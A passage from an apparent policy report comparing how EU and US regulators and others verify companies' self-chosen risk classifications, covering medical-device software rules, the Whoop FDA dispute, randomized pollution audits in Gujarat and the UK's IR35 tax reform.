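Medical devices range from sticking plasters to pacemakers, and many are now software. The European Union and the United States both sort devices into classes by risk. An EU manufacturer chooses the class of its own product, while in the US the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets the class for each type of device. A company there decides only whether its product is a device at all and whether a later change needs a new review.

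### How each system assigns a class

The EU sorts medical devices into four classes: I (low risk), IIa (low to medium), IIb (medium to high) and III (high). According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise the current rules, the class depends on a device's intended purpose and inherent risks. A notified body, an organisation authorised to assess products under EU law, must assess any device in Class IIa or above before it goes on sale. The manufacturer usually chooses and pays this body. For most Class I devices, the manufacturer itself declares that it has met the requirements.

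If a manufacturer classifies a Class IIb product as IIa, the notified body can object, and a national authority settles the dispute. If the manufacturer chooses Class I, no notified body reviews the product. The AI Act's exemption from the high-risk tier has the same weakness, because a company that claims the exemption also avoids the reviewer who might have disagreed.

In the US, a Class I device such as a tongue depressor usually goes on sale without FDA review. For most Class II devices, the company files a 510(k) notification to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, generally need premarket approval, which requires evidence from the company that the device is safe and effective. A company can use the De Novo route for a new type of device with low or moderate risk.

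After clearance, the company judges whether a change to the device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. If the company decides it could not, it records its reasons in its own files and sells the changed device without a new clearance.

| Decision | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Is the product a medical device? | The manufacturer decides | The company decides |
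| Which class does it belong in? | The manufacturer decides | The FDA decides, by type of device |
| Who reviews it before sale? | A notified body, from Class IIa up | The FDA, for most Class II and III devices |
| Does a change need a new review? | The manufacturer judges first | The company judges first |

### Software under the old European rules

Until May 2021, the EU classified medical devices under a 1993 directive that had no classification rule written for software. The directive treated software as an "active" device, one that runs on a power source, and put active devices in Class I unless a more specific rule applied. The specific rules described machines, such as equipment that delivers energy to the body or monitors vital functions. An app that calculated a drug dose, or judged from a photo whether a mole might be cancerous, could therefore be Class I. According to *Do Software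 MDR Class 1 Devices Exist*, by OpenRegulatory, a consultancy that advises software companies, Class I status let many start-ups sell innovative software without a notified body's slow and expensive approval.

Some developers did not even declare their apps as Class I. *Apps under the medical devices legislation*, a 2018 study by the Dutch public health institute (RIVM) for the health ministry, examined whether health and lifestyle apps followed device law. According to the abstract, which the news site Chemycal republished, RIVM could not find the required CE mark on over half of the apps that needed one. The CE mark is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements.

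A missing mark is a more basic failure than a wrong class because it suggests that the developer had not treated the app as a device. Ignorance is a plausible explanation, since most of the apps were free and RIVM acknowledged that the rules left room for interpretation about which apps were devices. A developer who knew the law could often have declared Class I without an outside assessment, so skipping the mark avoided relatively little work, though even a Class I manufacturer must compile technical documentation and evaluate the clinical evidence. The exploratory study does not show how many developers skipped the mark to avoid that work.

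The EU adopted its current Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) in 2017, after a scandal over breast implants that the French company PIP had filled with industrial silicone. Rule 11 of the regulation deals with software:

- Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa.
- It is Class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery.
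- It is Class III if the decision could cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
- Software that monitors physiological processes is Class IIa, or IIb if changes in a vital sign could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other software is Class I.

The last category is small, because most software with a medical purpose informs some decision about diagnosis or treatment. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, concluded that hardly any standalone software would remain in Class I, and the law firm Gleiss Lutz later wrote that virtually none had. Both are expert judgements about the rule's wording, not counts of products. If they are right, Rule 11 moved most Class I software up by at least one class. The dose calculator could move up three classes, from Class I to Class III, if a wrong dose could kill.

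A company that had put its dose calculator in Class I had often applied the directive correctly, so none of this is evidence of misconduct. The software had become more capable and doctors had come to rely on it more, while the default class stayed the same. This is classification drift in a rule that legislators wrote, much like the drift of a fixed compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. The size of the upward shift roughly measures how far the directive had fallen behind the risk.

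But it probably overstates the gap. Rule 11 depends on how severe the harm could be and gives little weight to its likelihood. An app that might contribute to a death once in ten million uses could land in the same class as one that might do so once in a thousand. Some of the shift therefore reflects a stricter way of measuring risk, and the Commission now thinks the rule puts some software in too high a class.

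Companies also disagree about what Rule 11 requires. OpenRegulatory's *The MDR Class I Software Situation* describes two official guidance documents. Under one, practically all software is Class IIa or higher, while the other gives a fertility-tracking app as an example of Class I. Other kinds of software were also on the market as Class I, and OpenRegulatory had heard that some national authorities used their own criteria. A company might not find out whether its classification was right until an authority audited it.

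Citeline's *Criticisms About EU MDR’s Rule 11 For Software Classification Are ‘Unfounded’* reports the opposite view from a consultant who had spent 300 hours writing a guide to the rule. About 500 people asked him for the guide in one month, which suggests that many companies were trying to classify their software properly and needed help.

The new classes also apply to existing products only after a long delay. A manufacturer that declared its software Class I before 26 May 2021 can keep selling it under the old arrangements until the end of 2028 if it meets certain conditions, such as having applied to a notified body by May 2024 and not significantly changing the product's design or purpose. Software that legislators considered too risky for Class I in 2017 can therefore stay on sale without a notified body's approval for more than 11 years after that decision.

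This gave companies a reason to declare Class I shortly before the deadline. A surge of declarations in early 2021 would show that they had responded to it, though declarations that followed the directive were lawful. Because of the ban on significant changes, a company that improves the safety of its software may lose the extension. Companies that want to keep the extension therefore have a reason to describe large changes as small ones.

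### The case for lowering the classes again

Manufacturers argue that the stricter regime has delayed useful products and driven others off the market. In its position paper *MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026), the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, complains of slow, unpredictable assessments and costly burdens. Delays matter particularly for software, which developers may update every few weeks. A start-up may also run out of money while it waits for a notified body, whereas under the directive it could have sold a Class I product immediately and used the revenue to improve it.

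The Commission accepts much of this argument. Its evaluation found that the new rules had made devices safer and the system more transparent, but at high and often disproportionate cost. Few notified bodies were authorised when the MDR took effect, which created a bottleneck. By December 2025 there were 51, in a European industry of more than 38,000 companies, though many of these make only Class I products and don't need a notified body. About 90% of the companies are small or medium-sized. The Commission warned that onerous requirements could lead manufacturers to delay devices or stop supplying them.

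The French Sénat cites a Commission figure that 60% of health professionals had faced a risk of shortages between 2022 and 2024. That figure covers devices in general and doesn't measure how many patients went without a particular app because of Rule 11. Some of the delay also came from the shortage of notified bodies, which more assessors would relieve without changing the classes. The manufacturers' case is strongest for simple software, where an assessment costs about as much as the product could earn and an error would do little harm.

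In December 2025 the Commission proposed lower classes for some devices, including software and reusable surgical instruments. According to *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the main benefit for manufacturers is that devices moved to the lowest class would no longer need notified-body assessment. At a conference covered in Al-Faruque's *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (2026), Commission official Nada Alkhayat defended the change to Rule 11, saying it was meant to match the class to the clinical risk and avoid raising it where the effect on patients is limited.

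Specialists disagree about how the proposed wording would classify medical software. deGRANDSON's *Most SaMD to be reclassified as MDR Class 1*, by a compliance consultancy, describes a rule under which software starts in Class I and moves up only for serious or critical situations. It expects the vast majority of medical software to end up in Class I. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* considers the change modest and expects almost all medical software to stay in Class IIa or above. Covington's *European Commission Announces Long-Awaited Proposal to Simplify EU Medical Device Regulations* (2025) says only that a broader range of software could fall into Class I.

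COCIR, a trade association for makers of medical imaging and health software, attributes the uncertainty to three expressions it finds too open to interpretation. The class would depend on whether software "informs" or "drives" a decision and whether it has a "risk of causing" harm. COCIR wants clearer wording, even though vague wording would give its members more room to choose the lower class. Companies that want to sell in every member state have reason to prefer a strict, predictable rule to a lenient one that each authority applies differently.

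The class also affects a product's tier under the AI Act, because AI in a medical device counts as high-risk only if the device needs an outside assessment. Moving an AI product from Class IIa to Class I would therefore remove both the notified body's assessment and the high-risk duties, so the manufacturer gains more from a lower class. Covington notes that the change to Rule 11 could reduce the Act's reach over medical software that uses AI. The Commission has separately proposed limiting how the Act applies to medical devices. If legislators agree, the device class will matter less under the Act.

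The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the member states must still agree on a final version. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records broad support among member states, although several were worried about the combined effect of the simplifications and governments still had work to do on the text. On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) announced a parliamentary vote for December. Parliament's public health committee has since adopted its position, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that it largely keeps the Commission's text.

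The International Diabetes Federation, a patient group, argues in *Simplifying the EU medical devices framework* (2026) that patient safety must stay at the core of the reform. People with diabetes rely on software for glucose readings and insulin doses, so a delay can deprive them of a better product, but a dosing error can put them in hospital.

### Whoop and the definition of a device

The FDA has put blood-pressure monitors in Class II, and a company in the US cannot choose a lower class for one, but it can argue that its product is not a medical device. Whoop, a Boston company that sells fitness wristbands, made that argument in 2025 after it launched its Blood Pressure Insights feature.

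SGB Online's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* explains that the user calibrates the band once with an ordinary cuff, and software then estimates the user's blood pressure each morning from heart rate, the variation between heartbeats and blood-flow patterns during sleep. Whoop said it had trained the model on more than 32,000 nights of sleep from over 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings.

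US law excludes software from the definition of a device if it is meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Whoop relied on this exclusion in two meetings with the FDA in May 2025 and in a letter in June. It compared the feature with common wearable features, such as tracking breathing rate.

The FDA disagreed, arguing in its *Warning Letter* (2025), sent on 14 July, that measuring blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the label says. The agency judges a product's purpose by its design and the circumstances of its sale as well as by the company's claims. Whoop's feature displayed its estimate on a green, yellow and orange gauge with a target range, and the company's website advertised "medical-grade" insights. The FDA had also treated other blood-pressure products as devices when their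 labels did not mention diagnosis. Whoop's disclaimers did not persuade the agency, partly because some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

The FDA also rejected the idea that the feature was low-risk. If a person with hypertension gets falsely low readings at home, a doctor who then measures a high value may attribute it to nerves, and the patient may go without treatment that would have prevented a stroke. Whoop said that the FDA had not questioned the accuracy of its readings. That is a fair point about the product, but FDA clearance exists so that someone outside the company checks the accuracy before people rely on it.

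Whoop first reacted by calling the letter an overreach (Newsio, *Whoop says FDA is ‘overstepping its authority’ with warning about blood pressure*, 2025). Some specialists were also surprised. Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger described the agency's approach as aggressive in *Blood Pressure Rising* (2025). They noted that less than a month before the letter, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whose department includes the FDA, had told Congress he would like all Americans to use wearables and named Whoop as one example.

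Whoop kept the feature running, although its chief executive, Will Ahmed, later wrote that many experts had told the company that removing it was the only way forward. On 6 January 2026 the FDA updated its guidance on wellness products. According to SGB Online, the agency now accepted that blood-pressure measurements used solely for wellness need not be regulated as medical devices. Whoop also changed the feature and its labelling. In its *Closeout Letter* (2026), dated 17 June, the FDA said it did not intend to enforce the device requirements for the modified version.

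The FDA did not say that it had been wrong in 2025 or that the feature was not a device. Under its wellness policy, it doesn't examine whether low-risk wellness products are devices. Both the product and the guidance had changed, and no court ruled on Whoop's original classification, so the case proves neither that Whoop under-classified the feature nor that it classified it correctly.

Whoop was probably not confused about the rules. It knew the procedure because it already had FDA clearance for its electrocardiogram feature, and it continued after the agency had repeatedly told it that the blood-pressure feature was a device. But it acted openly and gave its legal reasons, so this was a dispute about where the boundary lies rather than concealment. In the EU, drift occurred because the rules stayed the same while software became riskier. Here the regulator moved the boundary within six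 months of enforcing the old one, and a type of product it had called risky in 2025 could now avoid review.

### What the FDA cleared and what companies advertise

Because the FDA sets classes by device type, the AI products it has reviewed vary little in class. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices that the agency cleared up to 2023 and lists all of them as Class II. Of these, 668 went through the 510(k) route, 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval. Premarket approval is normally for Class III devices, so the Class II count may be slightly too high.

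Companies may still under-classify despite this uniformity, because the list includes only products that a company submitted to the FDA. If a developer decides that its software is a wellness product, or that a change is too small to need clearance, the product or change won't appear there. Companies that cannot choose a product's class still make these decisions, which can matter more than the class because a product outside the definition of a device is not subject to the device rules at all.

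The 510(k) route also lets devices drift from what the FDA first reviewed, even when the company classifies its product correctly. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a 2026 article, points out that a new product needs only substantial equivalence to an earlier one, which may itself have been cleared the same way. Many of those earlier devices lacked rigorous clinical validation. Each step can be small and reasonable, yet the latest device may do something that nobody considered when the FDA reviewed the first. OpenAI's rule that an adapted model ordinarily needs no new safeguards carries the same risk, but for medical devices an outside regulator, the FDA, has to clear every step.

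Differences between a device's clearance and its advertising could reveal changes that the company never submitted to the FDA. In *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023) compared the public 510(k) summaries of 119 devices with their marketing materials. They chose devices whose software resembled that of products on the FDA's list of AI devices. The marketing was consistent with the clearance for about 81% of the devices. They judged 15 devices (12.6%) discrepant because the company marketed AI abilities that the clearance did not cover, and another eight (6.7%) contentious.

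There are at least three possible explanations for the 15 discrepancies. A company may have added AI after clearance and decided that the change needed no new review, which would be under-classification if the change was significant. It may have called ordinary software "AI" because the term is fashionable, in which case the advertising was misleading but the clearance was adequate. Or the FDA may have reviewed the AI, but the short public summary didn't mention it. An inspector could tell which from the companies' change records, but researchers who rely on public documents cannot. The 12.6% is therefore an upper limit on unsubmitted AI features among the clearly discrepant devices in this sample, and it doesn't apply to AI devices in general.

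A related problem occurs in the EU, where a device's class depends on its statement of intended use. *How AI should be used in radiology* (2024) examined 139 such statements for commercial AI products. Of these, 56 contained disclaimers, and in 13 the disclaimer appeared to contradict the product's claims. Six products had wording such as "not for diagnostic use" although they claimed to help with diagnosis, triage or risk scoring. One chest-scan tool was supposed to help users confirm whether lesions were present, but its maker also stated that it did not directly generate any potential findings.

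A disclaimer like this could support an argument for a lower class, because Rule 11 depends on whether software informs diagnosis or treatment. A lawyer could equally have written it to limit the company's liability if a radiologist missed a tumour. The 13 contradictions are 9% of all the statements, and the study did not test whether any product was in the wrong class. The FDA's reasoning about Whoop suggests that an inspector might give more weight to what a product does than to what the company says it is not for.

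### Inspections and penalties

In the EU, choosing Class I also removes most routine inspections. Under the current rules, a notified body audits the manufacturer of a higher-class device every year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Cost-savings* (2025) criticises this schedule for ignoring a company's risk and record. The Commission wants more flexibility in how often audits happen.

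Notified bodies do not audit manufacturers of ordinary Class I software. National authorities must plan their market surveillance and check an adequate sample of devices, but the MDR does not set a minimum share for Class I. Over five years, a company that correctly puts its software in Class IIa can expect about five routine audits, while a competitor that wrongly puts the same software in Class I may have none. The chance of detection, *p*, therefore tends to be lowest for companies that have under-classified, unless national authorities deliberately target them.

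Each member state sets its own penalties. An authority can also order a company to correct the class or take the product off the market. Withdrawal could cost a start-up with one product far more than a fine, since certification by a notified body can take more than a year. But if the authority lets the company keep selling while it applies, the company has only postponed a cost that its honest competitors paid at the start. ECHA's demands for missing chemical data have the same weakness.

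US law used to require the FDA to inspect makers of Class II and III devices every two years, but set no interval for Class I. Since 2017 the agency has scheduled device inspections by risk, so makers of low-risk devices presumably still face fewer inspections. A company that considers its product a wellness tool need not register it as a device, and so may not appear on the inspection schedule. The FDA can find such products through their advertising, much as labour inspectors could use job advertisements to find employees whose classification as managers is doubtful. It met Whoop about the blood-pressure feature the month the feature launched. Software that a company sells to a few hospitals without advertising would be harder to find.

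In its warning to Whoop, the FDA threatened seizure of the product, a court order and fines. The law caps most civil fines for device violations at $15,000 each and $1 million in total per proceeding, before adjustment for inflation. The fine alone would not deter a company that earns several million dollars from an uncleared feature, though a court order to stop selling could cost it much more.

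Whoop kept the feature on sale through 11 months of these threats, and the FDA closed the matter without imposing a penalty. Other companies may conclude that holding out is cheaper than withdrawing a product. That would be risky, because the FDA limited its decision to Whoop's modified feature, and the guidance may not change in their favour before the agency goes to court.

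## Which verification designs held up

Weak checks explain much of the misclassification in chemicals, labour and medical devices, but governments have also tried stronger ones. These reforms can be compared by how much they reduced wrong classifications or false reports, what they cost, and whether the improvement lasted, though few governments have collected data on all three. The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution audits in India. Although pollution readings are not risk tiers, a factory that reports a reading just under the legal limit benefits in the same way as a company that claims a lower tier, because the regulator mostly leaves it alone.

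### Certifiers that the manufacturer chooses and pays

PIP, the French company behind the breast-implant scandal, declared that it used medical gel. A German patient later sued its notified body, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in that case, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit, and never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from the certifier. In March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures, French inspectors found that PIP was using industrial silicone.

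The court ruled that the law at the time required a notified body to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records only if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. A certifier could therefore follow the rules and still miss a simple fraud, although a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Because PIP deceived its certifier, the case is better evidence against announced visits and narrow document checks than against payment by the client. A government inspector who gave notice and read only the quality manual would probably have missed the fraud too.

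In 2012, reporters from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph tested more directly whether certifiers' need for clients affects their behaviour. Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012) recounts that they invented an all-metal artificial hip modelled on one that had been recalled worldwide over safety concerns. They presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations. The file included test results showing that the hip released potentially toxic amounts of metal into the body, yet Medindia reports that the design passed as acceptable. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that two notified bodies in Turkey told the reporters they would loosen requirements to speed up approval.

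SGS, one of the certifiers, replied that its technical review would have found the problem and that the hip would not have received a CE mark. That may be true. The reporters asked for quotations rather than finished certificates, so their test can't be used to calculate a rate of wrong approvals. The test does show certifiers competing for a client by offering an easier review. Deborah Cohen (2012), in *Notified bodies*, contrasted this arrangement with the one in the United States, where the FDA does its own assessments. Prescrire, a French medical journal, complained that the Commission's proposed rules still relied on notified bodies despite their conflicts of interest.

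The EU kept that arrangement but supervised the certifiers (notified bodies) more closely. In 2013 the Commission recommended that they audit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years. It also introduced joint assessments, in which officials from the Commission and other member states help the home country's authority examine a notified body. Before then, a certifier could be lenient as long as its national authority was too. The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 to fewer than 60 over the next few years. Joint assessments probably removed some weak certifiers, though others may have left because the work no longer paid. The MDR then made both reforms binding.

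Nobody has published a count of wrong certificates before and after these reforms, so their effect on accuracy is unknown. The delays they caused are clearer. Every notified body had to apply for a new authorisation under the MDR, and manufacturers needed new certificates from the few that had one. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications, and notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates. Because of this shortage of approved certifiers, legislators in 2023 extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the class, which kept many products on sale under certificates from the old system.

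### Auditors that the client cannot choose

The Indian state of Gujarat had a similar system for factories. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant hired and paid. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a new licence every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

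Audit prices suggested that these safeguards did not work. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. Visiting a typical textile plant three times and analysing the samples would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

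The researchers worked with the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
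- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate earned 35,000.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of these plants without telling the auditors in advance. The researchers could therefore compare the auditors' reported readings with the engineers' readings at the same plants, under both systems.

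Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers'. The repeat readings ruled out the possibility that plants had cleaned up just enough to comply.

Across all pollutants, the engineers found 56% of readings within the limits, while auditors reported almost 85%. The researchers used this gap of 29 percentage points to measure false compliance reports. Under the new system, it shrank to about 5 points. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

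Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audits. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary.) *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollution. But the fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants also strongly influenced the average. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

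The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions. Honest audits raised the chance of detection for every plant, but only the worst polluters had much to fear from it. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where it found pollution at less than one and a half times the limit, compared with more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit. Better verification of risk tiers would have the same limitation if authorities punished only extreme misclassification.

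Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control, and produced about $7,300 per plant in benefits. They call these figures tentative, and the benefit estimate depends heavily on how much harm a given amount of pollution does. The system removed most of the false reports while raising the fee for an audit by only 21,000 rupees, or about $420 at the time.

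The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because an auditor could accept a higher fee and still invent readings if nobody rechecked them, and rechecks would do less good if plants could still reward lenient auditors with repeat business. The accuracy bonus seems to have had some effect of its own, because reported pollution jumped when it began. But all auditors working for plants under the new rules became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

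The new system did not solve the problem of missing audits. Roughly 30% of plants in each group submitted no report, either because they thought the scheme did not cover them or because they preferred to risk a penalty. The researchers suspected that the non-reporting plants under the old system included especially dirty ones.

### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leaders approved the reform in 2012, and it took effect in 2015, after the High Court agreed. Software now assigns the auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. But according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by the organisation that supported the experiment, the regulator had still not introduced on-site rechecks four years later, and its officials read the audit reports instead. A former official told 3ie that the regulator had adopted only the suggestions that were feasible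 at the time and kept the rest for later.

Staff shortages may have been one obstacle. *Other important issues*, a chapter of the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, records that the state abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts in 2018, although the regulator's workload had grown severalfold. The national auditors also examined 26 environmental audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Some of the air readings did not match the regulator's own inspections or the sensors installed at the plants, and none of the reports were public. The mismatches suggest false reporting, but plants' emissions also vary from day to day. The national auditors gave no rate of false reports, and their sample included refineries and power stations, whereas most plants in the experiment were textile factories.

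Nobody knows whether the 80% fall lasted. Without regular rechecks, the regulator lost its best way to find out, and auditors had less reason to be honest. Random assignment also doesn't prevent a plant from bribing the auditor it gets. Duflo and colleagues warned that even the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with auditors.

Other states were slow to copy the system. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on versions of it but did not adopt one, partly because they had no system of private auditors to reform. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require registered auditors to be matched to projects by a random method. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also assign an agency to monitor auditors' performance, but that provision sets no minimum number of rechecks. India therefore does not yet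 guarantee the combination that worked in the experiment.

### Random inspections of the plants

During the same years, the economists also tested more frequent inspections on many of the same plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the regulator doubled its inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and had to choose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

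The regulator's own choices explain much of this disappointing result. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they went to half of them less than once a year, but may have gone ten times a year to those they expected to pollute most. The random visits found fewer extreme violators. In a simulation based on a model of the inspectors' choices, a targeted visit reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. That estimate is less certain than the experiment's finding that the extra visits did little.

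Random selection therefore worked well for assigning auditors to plants but badly for choosing which plants to inspect. A randomly assigned auditor is not beholden to the plant, but random inspections often go to plants that have no violations. Authorities still need some random inspections to measure how common violations are, as the American payroll audits showed, and these need not reduce the total improvement by much. Suppose an authority makes 100 inspections, and each targeted inspection achieves three units of improvement while each random one achieves one. With 80 targeted inspections and 20 random ones, it achieves 260 units instead of the 300 it would get by targeting them all, a loss of 13%, and gets an unbiased estimate of the violation rate.

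### Moving the decision to the client

The United Kingdom took a decision about tax status away from the people who benefited most from a wrong answer. Many British contractors work through companies they own, called personal service companies, and pay less tax than employees do. Under the IR35 rules, introduced in 2000, a contractor who works just like an employee must pay about the same tax as one. At first, the contractor's own company decided whether the rules applied. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the implementation of IR35 tax reforms* (2022) reports that HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, estimated in 2016 that only 10% of these companies applied the rules correctly. The lost tax came to £440 million in the 2016–17 financial year.

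In April 2017 the UK government made public bodies decide the tax status of contractors they hired through the contractors' own companies, and made them liable for mistakes. In April 2021 it extended the change to medium-sized and large organisations in the private and charity sectors. The hiring organisations had less to gain from a low-tax label than the contractors did. HMRC could also check one large employer instead of hundreds of tiny companies, so it was more likely to detect mislabelling for the same effort.

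In the first two years, at least 50,000 people who had worked through their own companies moved onto public payrolls. HMRC estimated that this brought in an extra £250 million in the first year, after subtracting the tax the contractors and their companies would have paid anyway, compared with the £150 million it had expected. Some of the increase may have had other causes, such as a general effort to use fewer contractors, but it is a large change after 17 years in which the rules had mostly failed.

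There is no later compliance rate to compare with the 10%. In May 2022, Parliament's Committee of Public Accounts was still asking HMRC for a robust estimate of how many public bodies had misclassified workers (*Lessons from implementing IR35 reforms*). More workers on payrolls could mean that hirers were classifying them correctly, or that hirers were putting real contractors on the payroll to be safe.

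Some government departments still erred in the other direction by wrongly treating workers as self-employed. Their 2020–21 accounts included £263 million in tax that they had paid or expected to owe as a result. The Department for Work and Pensions accounted for £87.9 million of this, the Ministry of Justice for £72 million and the Home Office for £29.5 million. HMRC found that none of the bodies it had caught had taken reasonable care. No department challenged these findings in court, so they remain HMRC's interpretation of an uncertain law.

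Giving the decision to a party with better incentives did not make the law easier to apply, and poor guidance contributed to the errors. HMRC published its full online classification tool only a month before the 2017 rules began. One question was whether the hirer would ever reject a substitute sent by the contractor. Many managers answered that they would always accept one, though their contracts gave them the right to refuse, and this could lead the tool to return the wrong status. The tool gave no answer in 15% of cases, rising to 20% after HMRC revised it in 2019.

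The penalties also gave clients a reason to be too strict and label doubtful cases as employees. A client that wrongly labels someone self-employed may have to pay the missing tax, whereas a client that wrongly labels a real contractor an employee passes much of the cost to the worker. Contractors told the Committee of Public Accounts that some clients had stopped hiring through personal service companies altogether. About 500 workers complained to HMRC that hirers had treated them incorrectly.

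It is unclear how common such over-classification was. HMRC said it had seen only limited evidence of "blanket assessments", in which a client gives everyone the same status without looking at individual cases. The National Audit Office found no clear evidence of the scale either. But over-classification was unlikely to come to light, because HMRC checked for unpaid tax and workers had no independent body to appeal to. Since 2021 a client has had to answer a worker's objection within 45 days, but the client decides whether the objection is right. A worker who still disagrees can only claim a refund from HMRC.

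When HMRC caught a mistake, it charged the client the full tax without deducting what the contractor had already paid, which meant the same income could be taxed twice. The contractor could then claim a refund, so a public body might end up paying all of the worker's tax. Until the government changed the law in 2024 to allow a deduction, a client's penalty for under-classification was larger than the tax the state had lost, which gave clients even more reason to choose the stricter label.

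Clients also had to carry out far more assessments. HMRC estimated their costs at only £35 a year for each personal service company, assuming the minimum work needed to comply. Public bodies told the National Audit Office that they had needed full-time staff and review panels, and some had trouble finding contractors or had to pay them more. Nobody has calculated the full cost. In September 2022 the government announced that it would repeal both stages of the reform, but it abandoned the plan less than four weeks later.

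### Presuming the stricter category

A presumption leaves the decision with the company but makes the company prove that the lower category is right. California and several other American states do this with the ABC test. They treat a worker as an employee unless the employer shows all three of the following:

- the worker is free from the employer's control;
- the work is outside the employer's usual business;
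- the worker has an independent trade or business of the same kind.

The second condition is the hardest to evade. A bakery can hire a plumber as a contractor, but it can't easily hire a baker as one, however much freedom it gives the baker. A presumption makes a wrong classification easier to overturn, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to check the classification.

State payroll audits from around 1998 give no sign that the ABC test alone keeps misclassification low. Connecticut, Maryland, Nebraska and New Jersey already used forms of the test for unemployment insurance, yet the share of employers misclassifying workers was lowest in New Jersey and highest in Connecticut. These rates can't be compared fairly with those of states that used other tests, because more arrangements count as wrong under a strict test.

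Exemptions can narrow a strict presumption, and companies have more reason to pay for one when the presumption costs them more. California extended the ABC test to most of its labour law in January 2020, but legislators exempted dozens of occupations, including many kinds of writers and musicians. Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on a ballot measure that let them keep their drivers as contractors, and voters passed it that November.

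Some of the people the test was meant to protect may have lost work. Palagashvili and colleagues at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, estimated in 2024 that self-employment fell by about 10% in the occupations the California law affected, and found no matching rise in regular jobs. Any such estimate is uncertain because the pandemic began two months after the law took effect and hit some occupations much harder than others. The study did not measure whether employers' classifications became more accurate.

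Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, the presumption of employment applies when the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a worker. Each country defines the facts that count. The presumption doesn't automatically apply in tax, criminal or social security cases, so a courier could win employee status in a labour court and still have to argue separately over unpaid social security contributions.

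Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so there are no results yet. Spain's similar presumption probably helped inspectors win their cases against Glovo, but the company still resisted for more than three years.

### Comparing the company's answer with someone else's records

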